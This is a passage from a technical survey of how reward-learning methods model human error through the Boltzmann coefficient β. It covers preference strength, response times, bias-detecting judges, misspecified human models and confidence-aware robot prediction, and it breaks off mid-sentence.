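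They suggest that weights help because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences. If so, stated strength partly indicates reliability. But it also reflects the size of the gap, so using it as β in the formula would distort the inferred gaps. Suppose 88% of raters choose A on each of two pairs, and they call A "slightly better" on one pair and "much better" on the other. With β = 1 for the slight preferences and β = 3 for the strong ones, the learner would infer gaps of 2 and 0.67, which wrongly gives the strong preference the smaller gap.

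The size of the weights is also arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a reward model for which the language model GPT-4o rated the strength of each preference. The ratings multiplied the loss by 1, 3 or 10. A strong preference therefore counted ten times as much as a slight one, compared with three times in Wang and colleagues' model.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the meaning of each level from the data instead. Their model treats the levels as ranges of the reward gap and fits the cut-offs between them:

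P(level k or lower) = σ(cut-off above level k − gap)

They compared this approach with margins, weights and a method that turns each level into a fixed probability. The tests covered three language models, two training sets and two benchmarks, giving twelve comparisons. Learned cut-offs that were symmetric between the two options had the best overall score in seven. Weights beat margins in seven comparisons and lost to them in five, so Wang and colleagues' result does not hold in every setting.

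In one comparison with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the learned cut-offs reduced the number of ranking errors from 433 to 282. The average size of an error also fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as evidence that the remaining errors concern ambiguous cases. But their method penalises large cut-offs, which limits the scale of the rewards, and the ordinary model has no such penalty. Because of the scale ambiguity, part of the fall in average error size may just be a change of units.

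### Response time

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap. If the thresholds are at +a and −a, then

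P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × gap))

average decision time = (a / gap) × tanh(a × gap)

The first formula is the Boltzmann choice model with β = 2a. A cautious person has a high threshold, and therefore a high β and long decision times.

Suppose one person has a = 1 and faces a gap of 1, while another has a = 2 and faces a gap of 0.5. Both choose the better option 88% of the time, so a learner can't distinguish them from their choices alone. But the second person takes four times as long on average. If the learner scores each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average score divided by the average time equals gap/a. The log-odds of the choices equal 2a × gap. These two quantities determine a and the gap, in units set by the noise in the evidence.

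In this model, each person keeps the same β throughout, and the response time helps to measure the gap. Response times are most useful on easy questions, where almost every choice is correct. With a = 1, accuracy rises only from 98.2% to 99.8% when the gap grows from 2 to 3, while the average decision time falls by about a third. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) also points out that choices are less informative as the gap grows.

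Li and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on three data sets of real choices and response times. Adding response times consistently reduced wrong guesses about a person's favourite option. In further simulations, the times helped most when preferences were strong and little when they were weak.

The experiment with tilted bars in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives direct evidence that response times carry this information. Over 31,854 judgements, average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. One choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, while one response time carried 0.035 bits. Even 0.035 bits is small, so a learner needs many response times to measure a gap well.

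Response times are harder to compare between people because some read more slowly than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps between the two options' rewards. The method doesn't add a β to the formula or a weight to the loss, and when a group has only one comparison, it reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. In simulations, it matched the ordinary model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

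Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on real data from MultiPref, which has four annotations for each pair of chatbot answers. Response time was not useful, possibly because it included the time annotators spent rating and justifying their choices. Using stated strength of preference improved the score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using agreement between the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement requires several people to judge every pair, so this figure doesn't mean 30% less work for a project that now collects one judgement per pair.

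### A language model that looks for bias

Horter and colleagues ask a language model, which they call the judge, how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. A well-known example is the conjunction fallacy. Many people who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge gives the chosen answer a bias score between 0 and 1, which sets the coefficient:

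β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − bias score)))

The threshold θ is the bias score at which β equals 0.5, and k determines how quickly β falls near θ. Horter and colleagues chose both values based on performance on validation data. For their larger data set, they used θ = 0.40 and k = 30. A bias score of 0.3 then gives β = 0.95, a score of 0.5 gives 0.05 and a score of 0.6 gives 0.002, so β is close to 1 or 0 except at scores near the threshold.

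The paper describes β as a weight, but its training settings put it inside the loss formula, −ln σ(β × gap). When the judge is right, the low-β choices mostly favour answers that the model learns to reject. These choices have negative gaps, so they have only a weak effect on training whether β is a weight or inside the formula.

They used two data sets of multiple-choice questions that tempt people into biased answers. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases. CogBias has about 30,000 cases on 30 biases, but they left out the cases on stereotyping. They reduced each question to one correct answer and one biased answer, and simulated the human labels. In the main experiment, every question had three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to tune a language model.

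On CogBias, the tuned model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before tuning. When β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or set at random, accuracy was about 2%. The fixed values were bound to fail because a shared β changes only the scale of the rewards, so the majority of labels still determines which answer is preferred. The table shows how the results on CogBias changed with the share of biased labels.

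| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | β from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also improved a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. On BRU, the judge's coefficients led to 49.2% correct answers, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed and random ones. The 49.2% score was 8.3 points higher than the untuned model's, but with only 21 test questions, that gain was not statistically significant. The CogBias model's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, did not change significantly.

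The improvement over a fixed β depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 points on each of the 21 bias types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point on the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate.

Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores and recalculated β. Even with a judge that was 57% accurate, the two coefficients differed more when the judge was right than when it was wrong. They did not train new models on these noisier values, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with a weak judge.

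### Is the judge correcting people or supplying the answer?

Each question has one correct and one biased answer, so a judge that identifies the biased answer has also identified the correct one. When there were equal numbers of correct and biased labels, the simulated human labels cancelled out and contained no information about which answer was right. The tuned model was still correct 82.7% of the time, almost the same as the judge's 82.2% accuracy on validation data, so this information must have come from the judge. Adding more biased labels made the model worse.

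In a calculation for the main experiment at a gap of 0, one correct label outweighs three biased ones only if its β is more than three times theirs. If the judge gives the biased answer a score of 0.6 and the correct one 0.4, β is about 0.0025 for the biased labels and about 0.5 for the correct one, so the correct label wins easily. If the judge mixes up the answers, the biased labels win by an even larger margin than they would without the judge.

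Horter and colleagues used BRU to test a judge that scored only how likely the situation was to cause bias, without looking at the chosen answer. All the labels on a question then had the same β, and accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. When the judge scored only the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%. They conclude that a correct choice in a misleading situation is valuable evidence that the learner should not discard. But the result also means that, when the majority is biased, the method works only if the judge favours one answer over another.

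For each type of bias in CogBias, Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one, and reversed its scores if it did. A judge that is right 20% of the time on one type of bias becomes 80% accurate after this reversal. This required 580 labelled examples across 29 types of bias.

The method may still be a useful way to transfer the judge's knowledge. Horter and colleagues expect a language model to find it easier to recognise a bias than to avoid it, and their results fit this. The untuned model answered correctly 42.4% of the time, while a related model, acting as the judge, recognised the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs after the reversals. But a designer who trusts the judge this much could train the reward model on the judge's preferences alone, and Horter and colleagues did not test that alternative.

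A better test of whether the judge corrects human noise would use human labels that are right more than half the time. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. If three people agree with each other and disagree with the judge, the people are right about 76% of the time. A good method should follow them in that case and follow the judge when only one person disagrees, which would make it more accurate than either source alone. The fixed ratios in the experiments ranged from one to five biased labels per correct label, so the human majority was never right.

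The approach is harder to justify where no answer is objectively correct. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism, and they defend the practice only for biases that psychologists have long studied. Even then, the model can misread a choice. Someone who turns down a favourable bet may be irrationally afraid of losing or unable to afford the loss.

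## Does fitting the coefficient help when people's errors are systematic?

Someone who is irrationally afraid of losing makes a systematic error when they turn down good bets, because the fear pushes every choice the same way. The Boltzmann choice model instead describes random error, which mostly affects close calls and averages out over many answers. Horter and colleagues point out that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as random error.

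The same bias can look random on some questions and systematic on others. Suppose an impatient person halves a reward's value for each day of delay, and must choose between rewards of 1 and 2, both two days away. They value the rewards at 0.25 and 0.5, so at β = 1 they pick the larger one 56% of the time. A patient person with β = 0.25 would pick it equally often, so a lower β̂ describes this choice perfectly.

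Now suppose the smaller reward is available today. The person still sees the later one as worth 0.5, so they take the smaller one 62% of the time. No positive β predicts this, because a Boltzmann rater would choose the better option more than half the time. More answers only increase the learner's confidence that the smaller reward is better.

### Three simulated biases

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting β helps when people are biased, using the coloured grid from their simulations of purely random error. Each simulated person plans by adding the reward of a step to the value of what follows, and each bias distorts this calculation.

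A myopic person multiplies the value of what follows by a number γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A person who attends to extremes values a step at its own reward or at (1 − α) × reward + α × value of what follows, whichever is larger. As α approaches 1, this person looks for the path with the highest single reward, regardless of the total. An optimist or pessimist multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(τ × the outcome's value) and rescales the results to sum to 1, with τ positive for the optimist and negative for the pessimist. All of these people choose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to their distorted values.

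For demonstrations, a fitted β led to lower regret than the default of 1 under myopia and attention to extremes. Under optimism and pessimism, fitting β made little difference, and regret grew as τ moved away from 0. Even where fitting helped, a learner with a fitted β often did much worse than one that knew the true bias. When the researchers gave one person both myopia and attention to extremes, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true bias. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could easily be chance.

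Part of the benefit of fitting came from using a lower coefficient. For myopic demonstrators, lowering the default to 0.5 brought its performance closer to that of the fitted value, while raising it to 5 made performance worse. The earlier advice to err low therefore seems to hold for myopic demonstrators too.

The effect also depended on the feedback type. Fitting helped substantially with myopic comparisons, although even the learner that knew the bias could recover the reward only over a narrower range of γ. With myopic stop commands, the improvement was slight and not significant. Some biases may not affect certain types of feedback at all. For example, someone comparing two finished routes doesn't have to predict chance events, so optimism about them needn't distort the answer. If a designer knows which bias to expect, switching to feedback it doesn't affect may work better than adjusting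 β.

### Why a good fit is not enough

To explain these results, Ghosal and colleagues first checked whether the best-fitting β stayed the same across reward functions. It was stable for myopia but varied more for optimism. The formulas suggest that this is because myopia shrinks equally distant rewards by the same factor, whatever their size, while optimism distorts the perceived chance of winning a large prize more than a small one. At τ = 3, an optimist treats a 10% chance of winning 1 as 69%, but a 10% chance of winning 0.5 as 33%. A β fitted on one reward function can therefore be wrong for another.

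They then used the KL divergence to measure how well each candidate reward, with the Boltzmann model, predicted the biased behaviour. The divergence is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the real ones and grows as they differ more. Under strong optimism or pessimism (τ = ±40), every candidate predicted the behaviour badly. Under extreme myopia (γ = 0.1), the divergence was close to 0 and β was stable, but a learner using the fitted β still did worse than one that knew the bias. In both cases all the candidates had nearly the same divergence, so the learner could not pick out the true reward from the behaviour.

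A learner can fit a person's choices well and still learn nothing about their preferences. For example, one route crosses a red tile and then a blue tile, and another crosses the blue one first. Red is worth 0.2 more than blue. A learner that assumes the person adds up the rewards gives both routes the same total under every candidate reward, so it predicts a 50–50 split at any β̂. A myopic person with γ = 0.1 takes the red-first route 54.5% of the time, which is close to that prediction. Every candidate reward therefore fits well, and none fits better than the others. A learner that modelled the myopia could infer from the same choices that the person prefers red.

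Results for the attention-to-extremes bias support this explanation. The best-fitting β was stable at every level of the bias, even where fitting failed. Fitting β worked about as well as knowing the bias when the candidates' divergences were widely spread. Ghosal and colleagues do not determine which biases keep the true reward distinguishable.

When all candidate rewards fit equally well, the learner stays unsure. The impatient person who takes 1 today over 2 later causes a worse problem, because a wrong reward fits their choices better than the true one and the learner becomes more confident in it with every answer.

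### When a small error in the human model matters

A designer can replace the Boltzmann model with a more realistic one, but no model of people will be exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small remaining error can distort the learned reward.

Their first theorem is discouraging for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any recorded demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This holds even though the recorded actions are the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take.

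In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether they want low or high numbers. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that if they want very low numbers, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. When the learner sees the number 1, it concludes that the person wants high numbers. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it less than 0.1% of the time, so the model is almost right about their behaviour and the misleading observation would almost never occur. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

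Their second theorem gives a condition that rules out such cases:

squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

Here c is the minimum curvature of the log-likelihood as the reward changes. A large c means that even nearby rewards predict noticeably different behaviour. With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. The learner picks the reward whose predictions are closest to the real behaviour. The true reward has some divergence D under the wrong model, so the learned reward can improve the fit by at most D. Because of the curvature, if the true reward is a distance d from the learned one, it must fit worse by at least c × d² / 2, so d² is at most 2D / c. The paper proves the bound differently and, at one step, averages over the wrong distribution, but the proof here doesn't depend on that step.

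Suppose β is 1 and the gap between two options is 1, so the model expects a person to pick the better option 73% of the time, but they pick it only 65%. The divergence is 0.016. If the designer knows the gap is between −2 and 2, c is 0.105, and the learned gap can be wrong by at most 0.55. The actual error is 0.38.

The bound also explains the result with the red and blue tiles. The model's error there was tiny, but the likelihood was the same for every reward, so c was 0 and the bound guaranteed nothing. Natural tasks can also violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best when the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between, so seeing the person move up supports two very different rewards.

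They also bound the divergence for people who misjudge chance events or undervalue the future. These bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but they can be too loose to be useful. In their grid tasks, if the model's discount factor is 0.98 and the person's is 0.9, the bound is about 1,200. A model that predicted random moves would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

The experimental results are more encouraging than these numbers. In three grid tasks and a game called Lunar Lander, where one simulated demonstrator was still learning to play, the reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the learned reward steadily improved.

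The improvement is unsurprising, since the last model in the series was exactly right. More usefully, no small model error along the way caused a sudden large reward error. But each task had only one unknown number to learn, such as the position of the landing pad, and a wrong model can cause more kinds of error when the reward has many unknown parts.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) takes a more general look at demonstrators who are still learning. It finds that knowing a person's performance approaches the best possible is not enough, in general, to recover their reward, because they may reveal too little about how they rank the worse actions. If the person follows the Boltzmann model, the reward error has a limit that depends on how often they visit each situation. But the paper notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every action,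 which a beginner doesn't.

### A known bias can reveal more than perfect choices

Bias can make the reward easier to learn when the learner models it correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour and gave the learner the correct model of each. Ghosal and colleagues largely follow their definitions of bias. In small random tasks with enough data, seven of the eight kinds had at least one setting from which the learner learned more than it did from perfect behaviour. The exception was the kind that distorts how large gains and losses seem.

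The reason is that perfect behaviour can be the same under many rewards. In the paper's driving example, a car can merge between two others, and the learner considers four possible rewards that weight speed differently. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if the weight on speed is high enough, and otherwise merges. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, which is no better than guessing, and 50% after watching the short-sighted one.

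Random error can help in the same way, as in the earlier example of the professor whose occasional mistakes reveal the distances between scores. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks the Boltzmann model's choice probabilities identify the reward completely, while perfect choices reveal nothing about it. The proof assumes that the learner knows those probabilities exactly, and estimating them well in practice takes many observations. In the random tasks, the researchers tried several levels of each bias and picked the most informative, so the results show how much a bias can help rather than how much a typical person's bias would.

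The advantage depends on having roughly the right model. When the learner assumed a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see the more distant one. The learner took this as evidence that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one, or better.

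This is a harsh test of the Boltzmann model because β = 10 is a high value. A learner that assumes β̂ = 0 ignores the feedback and keeps its prior, so the best β̂ is always at least as good as ignoring the feedback. Chan and colleagues did not test a fitted value, but they found that a learner that knew the type of bias often beat the Boltzmann model, even when it had the bias's strength wrong. Mistaking one form of myopia for another also did less harm than assuming no myopia.

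Optimism shows the limits of fitting β most clearly. It was the most informative bias in the random tasks when the learner knew about it, but it was also the bias for which Ghosal and colleagues found no benefit from fitting β. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that optimistic behaviour can contain plenty of evidence about the reward that a learner cannot extract by fitting a single β.

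### Fitting other errors beside β

The learner can also estimate several kinds of error together with the reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for three language models. No people took part, so the results don't show which errors people make.

The researchers start from the Boltzmann formula and add four numbers. A discount factor δ reduces the weight of later consequences. With probability ω, the model looks only one step ahead. A repetition term b raises or lowers the log-odds of the previous action, and with probability ε the model picks an action at random. The full formula is

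P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full planning) + ω × P(one step)] + ε / (number of actions)

where both probabilities inside the brackets follow the Boltzmann formula with the same β and b.

Observing people in different situations helps separate these errors. As in calibration, a spread of reward gaps helps distinguish random picks from a low β. Short-sighted planning makes no difference in a one-round game, so comparing short and long games helps identify it.

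The language models played three games about shared resources against a partner that followed a known rule. Prompts specified how much weight they should give to their own earnings, the partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. Abels and colleagues then inferred these preferences and the five error terms from the models' choices, and tested the resulting predictions on new scenarios.

Their model predicted choices better than three benchmarks that used the intended preferences: one with perfect planning, one with a fitted β, and one with all the error terms fitted. It also generally beat a fourth, which fitted the preferences but allowed almost no error. No benchmark fitted only the preferences and β, so these comparisons don't show how much the other four terms add.

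Adding terms also gives the learner more ways to explain the same choice. A small contribution to a common fund could mean that the player cares little about others, discounts the future or doesn't plan ahead. When the prompt told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another. The models may have followed the prompt less closely in the second game, or the formula may have fit their decisions less well. Abels and colleagues state that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

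### What a comparison model recovers when it is wrong

Most preference data for language models come from comparisons, and designers fit a plain Bradley–Terry model to them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when no reward function reproduces the choices, this fit converges to the rewards whose predicted probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

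The learned reward can therefore depend on which questions the designer asks, even with unlimited answers. In the earlier three-item example, the fit wrongly ranked B above A when all pairs were equally common. If people compared A with B 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would rank A first, even with the same preferences.

Fitted rewards can also reverse an average preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, two of each kind, where the comparisons favour one kind on average but the best-fitting rewards are higher on average for the other.

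A poor fit can at least warn the designer that something is wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes a systematic error that leaves no such trace. If each answer has a fixed pull on raters that is unrelated to its quality, such as a familiar format, the model fits perfectly and learns

learned reward = β × true reward + pull

Suppose an accurate answer is worth 2 and an inaccurate one is worth 1, but the inaccurate one has a confident style that exerts a pull of 1.5 on raters. At β = 1, the learned rewards are 2 and 2.5, so the model ranks the inaccurate answer higher.

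The paper finds signs of a similar effect in the experiment with tilted bars. For the same difference in quality, looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step in quality. But people may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it, so looking longer may not have caused the choice.

More careful raters would reduce the effect of the systematic error. If the true β were 2, the learned rewards in the example would be 4 and 3.5, which is the right order. Changing β̂ doesn't reduce the effect, because it rescales that error along with the reward.

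## How can a low coefficient show that no candidate reward fits?

If the true reward is missing from the hypothesis space, a better model of people's errors can't recover it, and ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't reveal that it is missing. The candidates' probabilities always sum to 1, so a candidate that explains the input badly can end up with a probability near 1 if the others explain it even worse.

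Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* with a simulated robot arm that a person steers from a keyboard. The robot tries to infer which known goal the person is heading for, so that it can help. The researchers moved the arm along the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. This path was unlikely under every known goal but less unlikely under one than the others, so the probability of that goal quickly rose to 1. A robot that used this probability to decide how much to help would have taken full control and steered to the wrong place.

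The tenant who cares only about brightness causes the same problem. Suppose the learner has two candidate rewards, one favouring larger flats and the other favouring cheaper ones. Each question offers a larger, more expensive flat and a smaller, cheaper one, with a reward gap of 1 under either candidate. The larger flat is brighter in six of ten questions, so the tenant picks it six times. With β fixed at 2, the learner gives the larger-flat candidate a probability of 98%. Yet under that candidate, these ten choices have a probability of only 1 in 10,600, lower than the 1 in 1,024 they would have if the tenant had flipped a fair coin for each one.

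### Inferring β along with the reward

The remedy is to treat β as unknown too. The learner assigns a probability to every combination of a candidate reward and a value of β, then updates these probabilities based on the person's choices. In a combination with β near 0, the choices have almost nothing to do with the candidate reward. The learner can therefore come close to concluding that no candidate fits, by giving most of the probability to such combinations.

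Suppose the learner allows β to be 0.1, 0.5 or 2 and starts with equal probabilities for all six combinations. The table shows its updated probabilities after ten answers.

| | Tenant picks the larger flat 6 times | 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the floor-area candidate | 64% | 98% |
| Probability that β = 0.1 | 53% | 5% |
| Probability that β = 0.5 | 44% | 12% |
| Probability that β = 2 | 3% | 84% |

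Six choices out of ten now raise the probability of the floor-area candidate only from 50% to 64%, because the learner has mostly ruled out a high β. Nine out of ten still raise it to 98%.

One comparison can't indicate here that neither candidate reward fits, because either answer agrees with one of them. A single demonstration can, because the person chose one path from a huge number, and that path may be mediocre under every candidate.

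### Predicting where a person will walk

This use of β began with collision avoidance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a small drone flies through a room where a person is walking. The drone assumes that the person wants to reach a known goal by the shortest route and chooses steps according to the Boltzmann model. The value of a step is minus the sum of its length and the distance left to the goal after it.

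Fisac and colleagues call the inferred β "model confidence" because it measures how well the drone's model predicts the person's movements. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the inferred β will be low if the drone's model doesn't include the spill.

Suppose the person is 5 metres from the goal and can step 1 metre towards it, to either side or directly away. These steps have values of −5, −6.1, −6.1 and −7. The model gives the direct step a probability above 99.99% at β = 10, but only 26% at β = 0.05. It gives a step to one particular side a probability of 1 in 59,000 at β = 10 and 25% at β = 0.05. If a drone considers these two values of β equally likely and then sees the person step to one side, it lowers the probability of β = 10 to below 0.01%. Fisac and colleagues do this calculation in real time with about ten values of β, spaced evenly on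 a logarithmic scale.

The drone also has to regain its confidence when the person becomes predictable again. Between observations, it moves its belief about β slightly back towards equal probabilities, so older steps count for less. If it moves 5% of the way each time, β = 10 becomes the more probable value again after about three direct steps, instead of about eight without this forgetting.

The drone predicts several steps ahead by applying the choice formula repeatedly and averaging over the values of β. The person's likely positions form a narrow band leading to the goal when β is high and spread widely around the person when β is low. The planner rejects any path on which the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment, allowing for how far the drone may drift from its planned path. When β falls, the likely positions spread into places previously rated safe, so the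 drone keeps a larger distance. Checking each moment separately underestimates the risk of the whole path, so Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to compensate.

A very low β may not make the drone even more cautious, because spreading the prediction over more of the room also lowers the probability that the person is at any one point. The room in the example is 3.66 metres square, and a collision means the drone enters a 0.3-metre square around the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the risk at any one point would be 0.7%, below the limit, although the allowance for drift would increase it.

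This might explain one of their results. In simulated flights past recorded walks, drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10 came closer to people avoiding the spill than a drone that inferred β did. The drone that inferred β also arrived sooner than both.

### Faster predictions, and cars

Later systems worked through every combination of β, goal and action, so they could make these predictions in real time for at most two people, and only with slow robots. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,192 random samples instead. Each sample consists of a β and a goal drawn from the current belief, followed by a series of steps drawn one at a time from the Boltzmann model. The samples are independent, so a graphics processor can compute them all at once.

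With five values of β and ten goals, predicting one person's next ten steps took 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor. The same method took 2.493 seconds in ordinary Python on a central processor, about 300 times as long. Compiling the code for the central processor reduced this to 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor itself made prediction about 29 times faster.

In tests with a real robot, the system made 11 predictions per second for five people with 21 possible goals. It made 45 per second for two people with eight possible goals, while the robot's controller ran on the same graphics processor.

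The robot became too cautious around several people because their predicted positions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues responded by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. They also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and differences between the model and real behaviour.

Confidence estimates can also work with predictors that aren't built on a reward function. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) adds a confidence estimate to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts traffic. In one scene, the network predicts that a car will wait at a stop sign because the cars around it are waiting, but the car runs the sign. Confidence drops as soon as the car moves. A self-driving car travelling at 21 metres per second then detects the danger 47.8 metres from the stop line, or 2.3 seconds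 away. Without the confidence estimate, it detects the danger only 5.83 metres away and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) uses a similar method for highway traffic but reverses the scale of β, so an infinite β means ignoring the prediction model.

### What a robot can do with low confidence

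When a robot learns its own goals from people, a mistake can affect everything it does afterwards, whereas a wrong prediction matters for only a few seconds. Bobu and colleagues therefore apply the idea to reward learning, where the robot's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The robot keeps a joint belief over the weights and β, and the inferred β is its situational confidence.

Because of the scale ambiguity, every weight vector must have the same length. Otherwise, a candidate could have a high β simply because its weights were small.

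The robot can respond to low confidence in several ways.

The robot finds the most probable β for each candidate reward. If all of these values are below a threshold, it stops and asks the person what they meant. Bobu and colleagues suggest this for tasks that a person and a robot share, such as carrying an object together. Since β has no absolute meaning, they recommend setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

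A robot doing its own task near a person may get an occasional push that none of its candidate rewards explains. It can use the same threshold to ignore the push and continue its task.

The robot can also give the input less weight by keeping its joint belief and planning for the average reward across the candidates. A low β leaves the candidates' probabilities close to the prior, so the input has little effect. In another version, the robot multiplies each candidate's reward by that candidate's β before averaging. If two equally probable candidates have β values of 5 and 0.5, the first counts ten times as much in the plan.

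### Learning from demonstrations

Exact joint inference is impractical for a robot arm because the denominator of the choice formula covers every possible trajectory. Bobu and colleagues replace this full set with a sample of 1,500 trajectories. They generate each one by picking a random weight vector of length 1 and computing the best trajectory for those weights.

They also reduce the unknowns to a grid. In their example, a robot moves a cup from a shelf to a table and knows three features, which measure efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1 before rescaling, which leaves 19 distinct candidates. There are nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, so the robot tracks 171 combinations and starts with equal probabilities. For each demonstration, it multiplies the probability of every combination by

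exp(β × reward of the demonstration) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over the 1,500 trajectories)

and rescales the results to sum to 1.

They illustrate the method with three demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Belief about the weights | Belief about β |
|---|---|---|
| Computed best path for staying close to the table | Concentrated on the correct weights | Highest value available |
| A person's attempt at the same task | Highest for the correct weights, but more spread out | Moderately high |
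| Computed best path for staying away from the person's body | Spread almost evenly over all 19 candidates | Lowest values |

The third demonstration is as skilful as the first, but its β is low because the robot has no feature for distance from the person.

The calibration rule from earlier explains the pattern. At the best-fitting β for a candidate, the average reward the model predicts equals the demonstration's reward. At β = 0, the model predicts the plain average reward of the 1,500 trajectories. So a demonstration that scores no better than this average under some candidate gets the lowest β available for that candidate.

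For example, suppose that under one candidate the rewards of the sampled trajectories follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the demonstration scores 2 above the average, the best-fitting β is about 2, which makes the demonstration 7.4 times as likely as under random choice. If it scores only 0.1 above the average, the best-fitting β is about 0.1, which makes the demonstration only 1.005 times as likely as under random choice. When no candidate fits better than this, the demonstration barely distinguishes between them, so the belief about the weights stays flat.

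The inferred β therefore depends on which trajectories are in the sample. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for how they generate the sample, although it worked well in practice. Every sampled trajectory is the best path for some mixture of the known features, so even an average one is fairly good. The same demonstration would get a different β if the sample consisted of random movements.

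The formula also leaves the demonstration out of the sum. If a demonstration's reward is at least 0.1 higher than that of every sampled trajectory, its "probability" at β = 100 is above 14, although no probability can exceed 1. Adding the demonstration to the sample would prevent this.

### Estimating β from a push

A physical correction leaves less time for calculation, because the person pushes the arm while it is moving and the robot has to update its weights and plan a new path almost immediately. Evaluating a grid over all the weights would be too slow.

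*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shortcut for this case. Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm away from their body, but the robot's only feature is the arm's distance from the table. If the push also moves the arm slightly downwards, ordinary learning infers that the person wants the arm closer to the table. But someone who wanted that could have pushed straight down with much less effort, so the extra effort suggests that the person wanted something else.

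To turn this into an estimate, the 2020 method assumes that the person first chooses the effect they want on the known features and then looks for an easy way to achieve it. Let u be the push they give, measured as a list of forces on the robot's joints, and let |u|² be its squared size. Among all pushes with the same effect on the known features, the Boltzmann model gives

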